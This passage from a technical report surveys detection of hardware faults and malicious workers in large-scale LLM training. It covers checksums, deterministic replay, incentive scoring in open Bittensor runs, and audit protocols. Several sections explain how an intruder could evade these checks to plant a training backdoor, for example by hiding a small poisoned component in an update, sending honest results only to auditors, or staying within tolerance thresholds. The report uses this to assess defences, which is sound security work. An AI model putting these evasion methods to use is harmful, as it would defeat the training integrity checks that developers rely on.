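The figures measure different things. The 37 interruptions include silent corruption and other numerical failures. Google's figure for Gemini 2.5 counts corrupted steps, and one bad chip can corrupt several steps before the system removes it.

ByteDance had one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, compared with one per 3.5 million for Llama 3. At ByteDance's rate, a cluster the size of Llama 3's would have an incident about every five days. Better detection at ByteDance may explain part of the difference. Three of its 18 incidents caused a visible failure, such as an invalid loss, and the other 15 raised no alarm in the training software, so developers without a system like AEGIS have probably undercounted. Meta estimated in 2025 that silent faults affect about one device in a thousand, which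 would mean about 16 GPUs in a cluster the size of Llama 3's.

### AEGIS: checking while the GPU works

AEGIS runs low-overhead checks during training and repeats any suspicious calculation later, when the GPU would otherwise be idle. It relies on deterministic software, so a healthy GPU always gets the same result from the same input, down to the last bit.

One check covers matrix multiplications, which take up most of the computing time. Suppose a GPU multiplies the row (1, 2) by a matrix with the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct result is (19, 22), which sums to 41. AEGIS also adds up the rows of the matrix, which gives 11 and 15, and calculates 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41. If the GPU had wrongly returned (27, 22), the two sums would differ. In general, the check is

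(AB)1 = A(B1)

where 1 stands for a column of ones. The right side takes far less work than the product AB because it only involves multiplying by a single column.

Ma and colleagues could not detect faults reliably with checksums of this kind. Lei and colleagues had the same trouble when they added up results that the GPU had already rounded to 16 bits, because rounding errors hid the faults. GPUs keep running totals in 32 bits while they multiply, so the team computed the checksum from those totals. In tests with artificial errors, the 32-bit version caught nearly every error about as large as the normal rounding difference, while the 16-bit version did so only for errors roughly 10,000 times as large.

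The attention calculation allows a different check. Attention gives each token a weighted average of values from other tokens, and the weights for each token add up to 1. In the backward pass, the same weights distribute the gradient among those values, so its total must stay the same:

sum of dV = sum of dO

Here dO is the incoming gradient and dV is the gradient the GPU passes to the values. A wrong weight usually breaks the equality.

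AEGIS also checks work that the GPU already does twice. To save memory, training software often discards activations after the forward pass and recalculates them in the backward pass. AEGIS compares short fingerprints of the two versions. Any difference is an error, so this check needs no threshold. It detected 12 of the 18 incidents.

When a checksum looks wrong, AEGIS saves the worst row of the result and the inputs needed to recalculate it, then queues the recalculation. Workers in a pipeline often wait for data from a neighbouring stage, and AEGIS uses these pauses to repeat the saved calculations. It reports a fault only if the repeated result differs from the original in at least one bit. The operators can then remove the GPU and resume training from the last saved copy of the model.

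In production, AEGIS slowed training by 0.86%, equivalent to losing about 140 GPUs in the Llama 3 run. Lei and colleagues kept the slowdown this low by checking only a sample of the matrix multiplications. With checksums on all of them, the average slowdown was 2.35%.

AEGIS traced the 18 incidents to 13 GPUs. As operators removed faulty GPUs, incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the deployment to 5 in the second. One incident came from a single flipped bit in GPU memory that error correction had missed. Rowhammer causes the same kind of error, so AEGIS could also catch an attack that flipped bits in those values.

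Lei and colleagues then tested AEGIS on eight machines with known faults. It detected all eight over ten training runs each, while the manufacturer's diagnostic tests, which take hours, detected only two. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the manufacturer's tests, because all eight machines had passed stress tests before entering the cluster, so the easily detected faults were already gone.

The team knows of one faulty GPU that AEGIS missed, whose errors occurred in a part of the program that AEGIS did not check. Periodic reruns of whole jobs found no others. But some faults show up so rarely that reruns could miss them too. When one GPU with a known defect trained a small model 50 times under identical settings, only one run came out differently.

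### SDCHunter: replaying the run on two halves of the cluster

Another ByteDance system, SDCHunter, runs only after something has gone wrong. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a job in which the loss spiked. Engineers restarted it several times from the same saved copy. The spike returned in the second run, did not occur in the third or fourth, and then reappeared at different steps. A software bug would normally cause a failure at the same point each time, so the engineers suspected the hardware. In such cases, engineers often spend days or weeks looking for a bug.

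SDCHunter shortens the search by comparing machines that should produce identical results. Computers round after every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result even on healthy machines. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and subtracting 1,000 leaves 0. If the computer subtracts first, the answer is 4. In an all-reduce, a broken network card can change the route that gradients take, and so the order in which workers add them. Zheng and colleagues therefore fixed the route, the order of additions and the random numbers for the whole training run. Step times changed by less than 0.01%, and debugging took 70% less time.

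Other developers have made training deterministic. Google replays steps to isolate faulty chips. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes a run on tens of thousands of accelerators in which any repeated step gave exactly the same loss.

After an alarm, SDCHunter works as follows, using the Llama 3 layout as an example:

1. It divides the 128 replicas into two halves of 64 and gives both halves the same text, so each replica has a twin.
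2. It reruns fewer than 100 steps from the last saved copy. Whenever one pipeline stage passes data to the next, the software records a hash of that data.
3. It compares the hashes. If a replica differs from its twin, one of them is faulty, and a third run on spare healthy machines shows which.
4. The operators remove the faulty replica's machines, and training resumes within an hour of the alarm.
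5. SDCHunter then reruns the problem step on the removed machines and on a healthy group, and compares hashes for every intermediate result. The first difference identifies the operation and the GPU that got it wrong.

Recording hashes only at the stage boundaries slows the replay by less than 4%. Recording them after every operation would make it take almost eight times as long.

SDCHunter had identified 40 defective GPUs by the time Zheng and colleagues wrote their paper. Standard tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs, and the hardware manufacturer's tools found only 30%. SDCHunter found every GPU that had been confirmed as defective, but it may have missed others whose faults nobody has discovered. When the team inserted artificial errors, SDCHunter caught 91% of them, after an average of three steps.

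A study of 23 of these GPUs suggests why tests before deployment are not enough. Only a quarter of the faults appeared before the GPU went into service, and 40% appeared after around a year. Some GPUs failed only on particular operations or ranges of numbers. Some faults appeared in every replay of the problem step, and others in as few as one in 100 million.

### Signals that need little extra computing

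Operators also watch signals that take almost no extra work on the GPU.

| Signal | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|
| Loss | a sudden jump or an invalid value |
| Length of the average gradient | a sudden jump |
| Length of each worker's gradient | one worker far from the others |
| Step time and network traffic | a slow or silent worker |
| Memory records | corrected errors, or damaged rows that the GPU has replaced |
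| Hashes of the weights | copies that should match but differ |

ByteDance's monitoring system treats a fivefold jump in the loss or the gradient's length as a fault, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*. It detects a lost GPU within 10 seconds and a crashed network card within 30.

These signals work well for machines that stop or slow down, but much less well for machines that calculate wrongly. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, monitoring loss and gradient length caught only 25% of the defective GPUs. With artificial errors, it caught about 16%, after more than 100 steps on average. In another test, the team randomly changed a tenth of the values in the calculation by up to 10%, and the loss initially moved by less than 5%. In the job on 32,000 GPUs, engineers sometimes noticed corruption only when they evaluated the model, and often had to search for the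 faulty server by hand.

The defective GPUs in Zheng's study also showed no unusual error counts, temperatures or clock speeds. Memory error correction missed the faults because it protects stored data, and the faults were in the circuits that calculate.

Hashes of the weights are more sensitive because they reveal even a single-bit difference. Poolside found them important for catching silent errors from defective GPUs, and they also exposed software bugs that would otherwise have appeared as slow drift. The fault in the machine with faulty arithmetic was also visible without hashes, because the average gradient reached a length of about a million.

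### False alarms

A check that examines every worker at every step has to be extraordinarily accurate. Suppose a run has 10,000 workers and a million steps, and the check wrongly accuses a healthy worker once in a million times. The run then produces

10,000 × 1,000,000 × (1/1,000,000) = 10,000

false alarms. With steps of eight seconds, the run lasts 93 days and an alarm goes off every 13 minutes. At ByteDance's rate, the same run would have about 11 real incidents, so even if the check caught all of them, only about one alarm in 900 would be real. If the operators removed a server after each alarm, they would remove each of the 1,250 servers eight times on average.

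The developer could raise the threshold until false alarms become very rare, but the check would then miss larger errors, and the right threshold is hard to determine. *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) aimed for a false-alarm probability of 2.44 × 10⁻¹⁰ per matrix row, or about one false alarm per million multiplications of matrices with 4,096 rows. The paper could measure only much more common deviations, on the order of one in 100, and extrapolated from those to the rarer ones. All the measurements came from one GPU model, and the paper warns against applying its threshold to other hardware.

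Google instead accepts many false alarms and keeps the work of handling each one small. While training Gemini 2.5, its system immediately repeated any step with suspicious metrics and compared checksums from each chip to find the source. About 0.25% of steps needed a repeat, and 6% of those repeats revealed real corruption. At those rates, a run of a million steps would have 2,500 repeats, 2,350 of them unnecessary. Google could identify a faulty chip within minutes, whereas earlier runs sometimes took many hours. Altenbernd and Wiesner also found that repeating the latest step after an alarm limited the damage in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters.

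Operators can also count alarms for each machine. In the example above, a healthy worker causes one false alarm per run on average. If the alarms are independent, the chance that it causes ten or more is about one in nine million, so a worker with ten alarms almost certainly has a problem. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) similarly proposes comparing each GPU's fault rate with the rest of the fleet and isolating GPUs that are getting worse.

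In practice, alarms from different workers are not fully independent. At the end of each step, AEGIS compares the size of the checksum differences across replicas and issues a warning if one worker is far outside the normal range. Of 21 warnings, 11 came from GPUs with confirmed faults and six from a single GPU in which offline tests found no fault. Three came from different GPUs while the model was warming up, when unusual numbers are common, so several healthy workers could raise alarms at the same stage of training.

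A developer with spare machines can tolerate removing some healthy ones. When a job hangs, ByteDance may remove a whole pipeline group of eight machines even though only one or two are faulty, because identifying them would leave thousands of GPUs idle.

### What would still work against an intruder

Many of these methods work because broken hardware is erratic. AEGIS compares two results from the same GPU, and a faulty circuit seldom makes exactly the same mistake twice, but a malicious program can give the same wrong answer both times. An intruder who controls the server can also switch off the checks or send false reports, since AEGIS runs on the machine it monitors. ByteDance's general monitoring system has a controller outside the training job, but it depends on data from software on each machine.

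SDCHunter has the advantage of comparing different machines. It relies on at least one of the two halves being healthy, which holds when only one server is corrupt. But it starts only after a visible anomaly, which a quiet attack doesn't cause, and it has to reproduce the fault. If the corrupt server computes correctly during the replay, the results from the two halves match and the search finds nothing.

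ByteDance's earlier replay method has the same weakness, because it misses a faulty machine that runs correctly in either of its two rounds. The method reruns a small version of the job on groups of machines, then regroups them and reruns it. With 24 machines, the search might use six groups of four, arranged differently each time. The faulty machine is the one that was in the failing group both times.

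If training is deterministic and an honest replay doesn't reproduce the original loss, something went wrong in the original run, even if the fault doesn't recur. To locate the fault, the developer would need hashes that the receiving workers recorded during that run, because a corrupt sender could record the hash of an honest result and send something else. In the Llama 3 layout, the sender and receiver are separate machines because the next layer is always on another server. The first hash that differs from the replay would narrow the fault to those two machines, and the developer could remove both.

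SDCHunter does not record hashes during normal training, because hashing at every step would slow the run. Zheng and colleagues hope to build the hashing into the software that sends the data, which could hide most of the extra time.

The other checks vary in how well they would work if a different machine ran them.

| Check | Who supplies the evidence now | Value against an intruder if run elsewhere |
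|---|---|---|
| Repeating a calculation | the suspect GPU | high, but it takes as much computing as the original |
| Matrix checksum | the suspect GPU | high with random weights, but the other machine needs the data |
| Length of a worker's gradient | the suspect worker, in a ring all-reduce | limited to gradients of unusual size |
| Hashes of the weights | every replica | high if replicas calculate the update separately, none if all receive the same false weights |
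| Memory errors and temperature | software on the suspect server | low, because a hostile program can run on healthy hardware |

The matrix checksum needs random weights because an intruder can make errors cancel in a plain sum. In the earlier example, the false result (27, 14) and the correct result (19, 22) both sum to 41. If the checking machine multiplies the second column by −1 before adding, the correct result gives 19 − 22 = −3 and the false one gives 27 − 14 = 13. As with BTARD's random direction, the checking machine must choose the weights after it receives the result. Small errors could still go undetected among the rounding differences.

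Meta describes a stronger option, in which spare machines called shadow nodes repeat training steps at random points in the run. If the results differ, training halts, and engineers investigate only the machines involved. This resembles a planned random audit. An intruder who doesn't know which steps the shadow nodes will repeat can't behave well only during those steps. Meta warns that the method requires major changes to the training algorithm and moves a lot of extra data.

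Operators could also catch an intruder without realising it. The GPU that caused six AEGIS warnings in a month passed every offline test. It was much more likely to have a hardware fault, but an intruder who stopped when the tests began would leave the same record. An operator who replaces such a machine without examining its software or checking how someone could have gained access to it would not find out if the next case was an attack.

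## Field records: training runs open to untrusted participants

Records from closed clusters mostly concern broken hardware. Some projects train language models over the internet on strangers' machines, and their operators have encountered deliberate cheating. Several of these projects pay in cryptocurrency, so a participant can profit by collecting payment without doing the work.

### Who could join

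Some training runs over the internet accepted only approved participants. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on up to 14 nodes from such participants. Nous Research also used approved participants to train Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model, on its Psyche network. Nous Research's *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana* explains that the company would screen computing providers during the test phase. According to LambdaClass' *Lambda's new strategic partnership with Nous Research*, some Psyche nodes act as witnesses and verify the results they receive. These runs provide little evidence about cheating because the organisers chose the participants.

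Three other runs let anyone join. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) describe Templar-1B in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*. To their knowledge, it was the first run to pretrain a language model without any approval process. It used Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own currency, and about 200 GPUs, according to Learn Bittensor's *τemplar*, a page from the network's community. The same team then trained a model 60 times as large. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) present that run in *Covenant-72B* as the largest of its kind.

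*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes the safer arrangement Prime Intellect used for its next model. Strangers only generated the text that the model learned from, and the company calculated every weight update on its own machines.

| Run | Parameters | Participants | What they sent | Share left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templar-1B | 1.2 billion | about 200 GPUs | weight updates | no figure published |
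| Covenant-72B | 72.7 billion | at least 70 in total, 24.4 active at a time on average | weight updates | 31% |
| INTELLECT-2 | 32 billion | 18 contributors thanked by name, including some apparent team members | answers to problems | no figure published |

Covenant-72B averaged 24.4 active participants per round and used 16.9 updates, leaving out about 31%. The run used at most 20 updates per round, so that limit alone excluded at least 4.4 participants on average. The report doesn't separate dishonest updates from weak, late or surplus ones, so the 31% doesn't measure how many participants cheated.

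Both Bittensor runs produced working models. Templar-1B scored within half a percentage point of a conventionally trained model of the same size on three standard tests. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on almost twice as much text. *ImportAI 449* (Clark, 2026) compares Covenant-72B with standard models of 2023 or 2024.

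BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reports that the team's founder announced on April 10, 2026 that the team was leaving Bittensor. The article also describes plans for a much larger successor, which may provide more evidence, though not from the same team.

### How Gauntlet scores an update

Both Bittensor runs used a scoring system named Gauntlet. In each round, participants train on their own machines and upload an update, the change they propose to the model's weights, to cloud storage that everyone can read. A validator, who has deposited cryptocurrency as security, then measures how much each update lowers the loss:

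LossScore = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

Here θ is the current weights, Δ is the participant's update, β is a small step size and D is a random sample of the training text. The numbers below are invented. Suppose the loss on D is 2.500 before any update.

| Participant | Loss after the update | LossScore |
|---|---|---|
| A, who trained on twice the usual amount of text | 2.494 | 0.006 |
| B, who trained on the usual amount | 2.496 | 0.004 |
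| C, who copied B's update | 2.496 | 0.004 |
| D, who sent random numbers | 2.503 | −0.003 |

Scores vary a lot from one round to the next, even when a participant does nothing differently, so the validator uses only the ranking. In Templar-1B, validators could compare five participants per round, and they used the rankings to adjust each participant's long-term rating, much as game sites rate players.

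This test can't tell B from C, so Gauntlet has a second one. Each participant must train on text that the system assigns to it for that round, and the validator measures the score on this text too. B's update might lower the loss on B's text by 0.005, slightly more than on random text, because B trained on it. C's copy has no such advantage on C's text. The validator records s = +1 if the assigned text improved more than the random text and s = −1 if it improved less, and keeps a running average:

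μ ← γμ + (1 − γ)s

The constant γ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the average μ changes. If B passes this test 80% of the time, its μ settles around 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. C passes about half the time, so its μ stays near zero. The final score is μ multiplied by the rating. With a rating of 25 each, B would score 15 and C about zero.

To set the payments, the validator subtracts the lowest score from all the others and squares the results. For example, participants 15 and 10 points above the lowest score receive 225 and 100 shares, respectively. Squaring makes it more profitable to run one strong participant than to split the same GPUs among several weak ones.

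Validators also run checks that need less computation on many more participants. They verify that each update arrived on time and in the right format, and compare a few of the participant's weights with their own. Each failure multiplies μ by 0.75, so five failures in a row cut it to less than a quarter of its earlier value. In Templar-1B, the 15 participants with the best scores then contributed equally to the average.

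### What the cheats did

Learn Bittensor describes several kinds of cheating on Templar. Some participants copied other people's updates. Others worked honestly until they had a high rating, then switched off their machines and kept benefiting from the long-term rating, which is designed to respond slowly.

The most damaging attack was much simpler. Someone sent updates with very large values one Christmas Day, which disrupted the entire run and took the developers 48 hours to fix. Blanchard and colleagues proved that plain averaging has this weakness. Lidin and colleagues point out that scoring can't stop such an attack in time, because one huge update can do the damage before the sender's score falls. Templar-1B therefore rescaled every update to the same length before averaging. Covenant-72B scaled updates relative to their median length.

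Participants also changed the training procedure in ways that helped. The loss in Templar-1B fell faster during the first half of the run than in the conventional comparison run, probably because some participants processed extra text to earn more. In the larger run, the organisers could only estimate how much text participants had used. Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One* explains that the team shortened the time allowed per round when participants found ways to work faster.

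Paid participants look for weaknesses in a reward system. They "broke" the first version of a later Covenant contest within a day, according to TAO Daily's *Covenant AI's TGIF Recap*. Payment may also be a poor measure of good work. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) analysed nearly two years of network-wide data and found that earnings depended strongly on the size of a participant's deposit and only weakly on performance.

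### TOPLOC: checking text instead of updates

INTELLECT-2 used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. Generating the attempts took about 4.5 times as much computing as the training, so the company could give most of the work to untrusted participants without letting them change the weights.

A participant could still save money by using a smaller or less precise model. To detect this, Prime Intellect used TOPLOC, a method that Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) designed for checking rented language models. After every 32 tokens, the participant's software takes the 128 largest values in the model's final activations and encodes them, with their positions, in a 258-byte proof. The verifier runs the finished text through the correct model and compares the values with those in the proof.

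The check must allow for small differences because different GPUs round differently. Rounding changes large activations little, so TOPLOC checks only those. Verification is up to 100 times faster than generation because the verifier can process all the tokens of a finished text at once, while the participant had to produce them one after another. In tests, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms.

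Prime Intellect added checks against other shortcuts. The software used a fixed formula to choose each participant's problems, so nobody could pick the easy ones. An answer also had to end at a plausible point, which stopped participants from cutting it short to save computing power. When a file failed a check, the company penalised the participant and removed them from the run.

Jaghouar and colleagues don't report how often this happened. The only figure comes from a later project in which strangers generated a dataset of four million answers on 1,253 GPUs. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) reports 37 penalties and counts all of them as false alarms, a rate of 0.000925%. It gives no number for real cheats, so we can't tell whether there were none or some went unnoticed.

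Participants calculated the rewards for their own answers, and the listed checks only required each reported value to lie within a permitted range. A participant could perhaps have sabotaged the run by reporting a high reward for a bad answer. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) explores attacks on decentralised reinforcement learning in which one participant teaches malicious behaviour to other participants' models. It reports that no active system of this kind was known to pay participants, so nobody had yet tested these defences against people with money at stake.

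### Why these records don't rule out backdoors

The cheaters that operators caught were trying to save computing power or break the run. Someone planting a backdoor has no reason to do either. They can train honestly on the assigned text, collect the payment, and add a small change that affects the model's output only when the trigger appears.

Gauntlet would probably not detect a small hidden part of an update. If the honest part lowers the loss on random text by 0.0040 and the hidden part raises it by 0.0001, the score is 0.0039. The 0.0001 difference is tiny compared with the normal variation between rounds. The second test would not help either, because the participant did train on the assigned text.

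A participant in Covenant-72B also had more influence than a replica in the Llama 3 run. It supplied about 6% of each average, which combined about 17 updates, and this was more than seven times the share of a Llama 3 replica. Each participant trained for 30 steps per round on 192 passages of 2,048 tokens per step, or about 11.8 million tokens per round. The 420,000 poisoned tokens that were enough for the gibberish backdoor of Souly and colleagues would be less than 4% of that. An attack might still have failed, because the backdoor could have faded during the remaining rounds.

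None of the three reports describes a search for backdoors in the finished model, and nobody else appears to have published one. The teams tested general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, programming and the ability to follow instructions, and a backdoored model could pass all of these tests. Outside researchers could examine the intermediate and final versions of its model that Covenant AI has published, but they would have to search for a trigger without knowing what it was.

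Loss scoring would also be harder to use if participants held only part of a model. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) proposes an open network that uses pipeline parallelism, in which participants exchange activations. Ersoy and colleagues planted their backdoor from a single pipeline stage, and the SENTINEL monitor tended to miss weaker attacks.

### Open runs and closed clusters

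An attacker has a much easier time entering an open run, but other people can examine what they send.

| | Covenant-72B | Llama 3 layout |
|---|---|---|
| How an attacker gets in | registers with suitable hardware | has to compromise a server |
| Software on the machine | whatever the participant chooses | whatever the developer approved, until an intruder changes it |
| Largest share of the average | about 6% per participant | 0.8% per replica |
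| Part of the model on one server | all of it | about a sixteenth of the layers |
| Who can inspect an individual update | everyone | nobody, in a ring all-reduce |
| Who calculates the new weights | every participant, from the same uploads | each worker, for its own piece |

Each Covenant-72B participant calculated the new weights independently, so no participant could send the others false weights, as a corrupt node in the Llama 3 layout could. The exception in Gauntlet is the validator with the largest deposit, who supplies the saved model to participants who join late and decides whose updates count. Controlling that validator would be more like controlling the developer's own systems than controlling one worker.

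A closed cluster could also use the loss test. Covenant-72B participants sent only a small selection of heavily compressed values, about 2 gigabytes per 20-minute round. A Llama 3 replica produces 810 gigabytes of gradient at every step, but its 128 workers could send their shards directly to a spare replica in about 0.13 seconds at full network speed. The spare replica would add 0.8% to the run's GPU count and could test each of the other replicas about every 17 minutes.

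A corrupt server could defeat this test by sending an honest gradient to the spare replica and a false one to the all-reduce. Bittensor participants can't do that, because the validator scores the same file that everyone averages. But a developer running a closed cluster can use a stronger test. It chooses the text, software and settings, so another machine can repeat a worker's calculation and check the result exactly. Gauntlet's validator can't do this, because participants choose their own settings and can use extra text, so there is no single correct update to compare theirs with.

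## Audit tests: recomputing a worker's steps

Repeating every worker's calculations on another machine multiplies the computation needed for training, so much of the later research is about ways to repeat only a small sample of them.

### Several workers, one gradient

A majority vote needs three copies of each gradient to overrule one malicious worker. At that rate, Meta's 16,384 GPUs would have done the useful work of about 5,500. This redundancy lets DRACO, an early voting system, produce exactly the same result as a run without attackers, according to *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training* (Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy, 2022).

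DETOX, a later system, needs fewer copies when there are many malicious workers. Small groups of workers vote on each gradient, and a robust rule then combines the groups' results, so a few lost votes do little harm. Its guarantee requires that fewer than one worker in 40 is malicious and that the malicious workers are scattered at random. An attacker who can choose which workers to corrupt takes over a majority in some groups. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy designed ByzShield to counter that attacker by distributing the copies so that any small set of workers has as few tasks in common as possible. This cut the fraction of corrupted gradients by 36% on average compared with earlier systems. It doesn't help against a single malicious worker, who is already outvoted in every group of three.

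Comparing copies can also identify the malicious workers. If f workers are malicious, an honest worker disagrees with at most those f, so a worker that disagrees with f + 1 or more must be malicious. Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy built a scheme on this rule that reshuffles the tasks at every step. In their experiments, it found all the attackers within about five steps when the attackers coordinated only loosely. All these schemes compute every gradient several times and rely on a trusted central server to collect the copies.

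### Replaying a random sample

A spot check replays only a share q of the steps, chosen at random. Each corrupt step escapes with probability 1 − q, so if a worker corrupts k steps, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

| Corrupt steps (k) | 1% replayed | 5% replayed | 10% replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 65% |
| 42 | 34% | 88% | 99% |
| 250 | 92% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

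The poisoned text in Souly's gibberish backdoor attack would fill 42 steps of one replica in a run with 1,000 replicas. To have a 95% chance of catching it, a developer would have to replay about 7% of the run. If the attacker spread the same text over 250 steps, replaying 1% would nearly be enough, which would take about 164 GPUs for a run the size of Llama 3's.

The number k counts only the steps that the worker computed wrongly. As Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *REPLAYAUDIT*, a false update alters the weights for the rest of the run, but every later step may be a correct calculation from those altered weights, so replaying the later steps would show nothing wrong. An attacker therefore does best to do the harm in as few steps as possible. Averaging, clipping and robust aggregation limit what a gradient can do in one step, which helps the auditor by forcing the attacker to tamper more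 often. They don't limit the finished weights that a Llama 3 worker sends to the other replicas, so a single corrupt step there could be enough.

### What a replay needs

A training step turns a starting state and a batch of text into a new state. According to Xia and colleagues, the starting state includes the weights, the optimizer's running averages, the step counters, the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random-number generator and the position in the data. An auditor who restores only the weights may fail to reproduce an honest worker's result.

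The auditor also needs a record of what the worker claimed, and the worker must commit to it before anyone picks the steps to check. *SciCheck* (2026) describes a typical sequence, in which the trainer divides the run into segments and stores each segment's starting state, batch numbers and final weights. The trainer then combines the hashes of these records into a Merkle root and publishes it. After that, the verifier draws the segments to check, using a random number that did not exist when the root was published, such as the hash of the next block on a public ledger. Otherwise a worker could cheat only in the steps that nobody would check, or correct its records after the draw.

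The replay has to run on a machine that the attacker doesn't control, because a compromised server could falsely report a match. The auditor can use its own machines, or several machines with an honest majority. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) runs the replay in a trusted execution environment on the provider's premises, because the provider doesn't want to reveal its weights.

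Checking one shard takes more records than checking a whole replica. A worker in the middle of a pipeline starts from activations that another worker sent, so the auditor can't repeat its calculation from the training text alone. AFTUNE, a system built by Jin and colleagues, divides training into blocks of, for example, four layers and eight steps. It stores the activations and activation gradients at the block's edges for every step, and the weights and optimizer state at the beginning and end of the block. The auditor can recompute everything inside the block from these records. One block's output is the next block's input, so AFTUNE stores only one copy at each edge.

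In the Llama 3 layout, activations leave the server after every layer, so the developer would have to record them each time. Otherwise the auditor would have to rerun the whole replica on 128 GPUs instead of eight. The neighbouring servers should supply these records, not the suspected one.

### Why honest reruns differ

Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of a computer's result. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) list further causes in *OPEN-1B*. When calculating 1.1 × 1.1 − 1.2 with two significant digits, one chip may round 1.21 to 1.2 before subtracting and get 0, while another rounds only at the end and gets 0.01. Some chips also replace extremely small numbers with zero, and different chips draw different random numbers from the same seed. An auditor who compares hashes would therefore accuse honest workers.

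One remedy is to make every rerun identical. ByteDance found that this can slow training very little on identical hardware, but other measured slowdowns are much larger. Xia and colleagues measured a slowdown of 13% for a 7-billion-parameter model with sequences of 512 tokens, and 50% with 2,048 tokens. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) report a slowdown of 1.6% to 8.2% for a model of the same size on eight H100s, and attribute most of it to the backward pass of attention. They also warn that large all-reduces between the GPUs in one server, which tensor parallelism needs, lose 64% to 89% of their bandwidth in a deterministic configuration.

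Getting identical results on different kinds of chips takes much more computing. Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 48 H100s so that anyone can replay any step on a single machine, even one with an Apple processor, and get exactly the same bits. This took about five times as much computing as training with ordinary software. Hashing the complete state took about six of the roughly 28 seconds in each step. The team used 8-bit arithmetic to limit the slowdown, and the final loss was about 0.2 higher than in a 16-bit run with ordinary software. A developer whose GPUs are all of one type can avoid this overhead.

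The other remedy is to tolerate small differences. The auditor measures how much honest reruns differ and raises an alarm only above that level. This works with ordinary software, but an attacker can avoid detection by keeping changes within the tolerance.

### From Proof-of-Learning to OVIG

Proof-of-Learning, a 2021 protocol, used this kind of tolerance. The trainer stored intermediate weights and the data order. The verifier replayed some intervals, starting with those in which the weights had changed most, and accepted the result if its own final weights were close enough to the trainer's. Xia and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis in which attackers could accumulate small shifts that stayed within the permitted distance. A backdoor may also need only small changes to the weights, so *Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) considers the protocol ineffective against one.

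Su and colleagues tested a distance check like this against an attacker who added as much of a harmful direction to the gradient as the check allowed. The attacker tried to change 100 chosen predictions of a 4-billion-parameter language model. No predictions changed when the auditor compared weights after every step, but all 100 changed when it compared them every 2,000 steps. On an image classifier, 60% of the attempts succeeded even with a comparison after every step. A single distance for the whole model can miss an attack because a large change to a few weights barely affects the total.

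OVIG, proposed by Su and colleagues, compares gradients instead. Using the same batch, the auditor computes one gradient at the weights from its own replay and another at the weights the trainer claimed. It sorts the differences between the two gradients and checks the values at several percentiles against limits. The limits are the largest differences that honest reruns produced on ten GPU models, multiplied by a safety factor of three. In the same test, the attacker changed no predictions, whether the auditor compared every step or every 2,000 steps. Without the safety factor, honest runs failed the check at most 0.43% of the time. When the team reused a threshold on a different dataset, up to 1.1% of honest intervals failed.

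The table compares OVIG with the three other recent systems. All four deal with fine-tuning, and the largest model has 14 billion parameters.

| System | Tested on | Extra computing or time |
|---|---|---|
| PoTS (Seddik and colleagues) | full fine-tuning, 0.5–1.5 billion parameters | each check takes as little as a third of a training step |
| AFTUNE (Jin and colleagues) | language models with 8 and 14 billion parameters | training takes 11–36% longer, plus the replay |
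| OVIG (Su and colleagues) | 25 million trained weights in a 4-billion-parameter model | 14.3% in a modelled run with 5% audited |
| ReplayAudit (Xia and colleagues) | small adapters for models with 1.5–14 billion parameters | 13–50% for determinism at 7 billion parameters, plus the replay |

PoTS saves time by recomputing the update of only the last layers after each step. Poisoned data shifts these layers strongly, and for most of the models the check detected the poisoning when a tenth of the batch contained the trigger. For Llama 3.2 1B, it detected the shift only when half the batch was poisoned, although poisoning a quarter was enough for the backdoor to succeed on 88% of triggered prompts. Including a few more layers in the check improved detection. But PoTS would miss an attacker who falsified only the update of the earlier layers, because the recomputed layers would still be correct.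 Ersoy's attacker, who controlled a stage in the middle of the model, did something similar.

AFTUNE is weakest at detecting tampering confined to one step. Jin and colleagues calculate that a client who replays 5% of the blocks has a 99% chance of noticing that the provider skipped half the training. If the provider instead alters a tenth of the weights at one step, the client has only a 50% chance of noticing, even after replaying half of all blocks. Detection is much more likely when the client knows which blocks to check. If the provider poisons 10% of the data, replaying a tenth of the blocks that take in the text gives a 98% chance of catching it, while replaying a random fifth of all blocks gives only 36%.

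OVIG leaves out attacks on the optimizer state, which matters because AdamW's running averages influence many later updates. Its overhead estimate comes from training with a simpler optimizer that keeps no such state. OVIG also relies on fines. If 5% of the run is audited, a provider that cheats in a single interval has a 95% chance of escaping detection, so Su and colleagues require a deposit to make cheating unprofitable. This doesn't deter an intruder, who has no deposit to lose.

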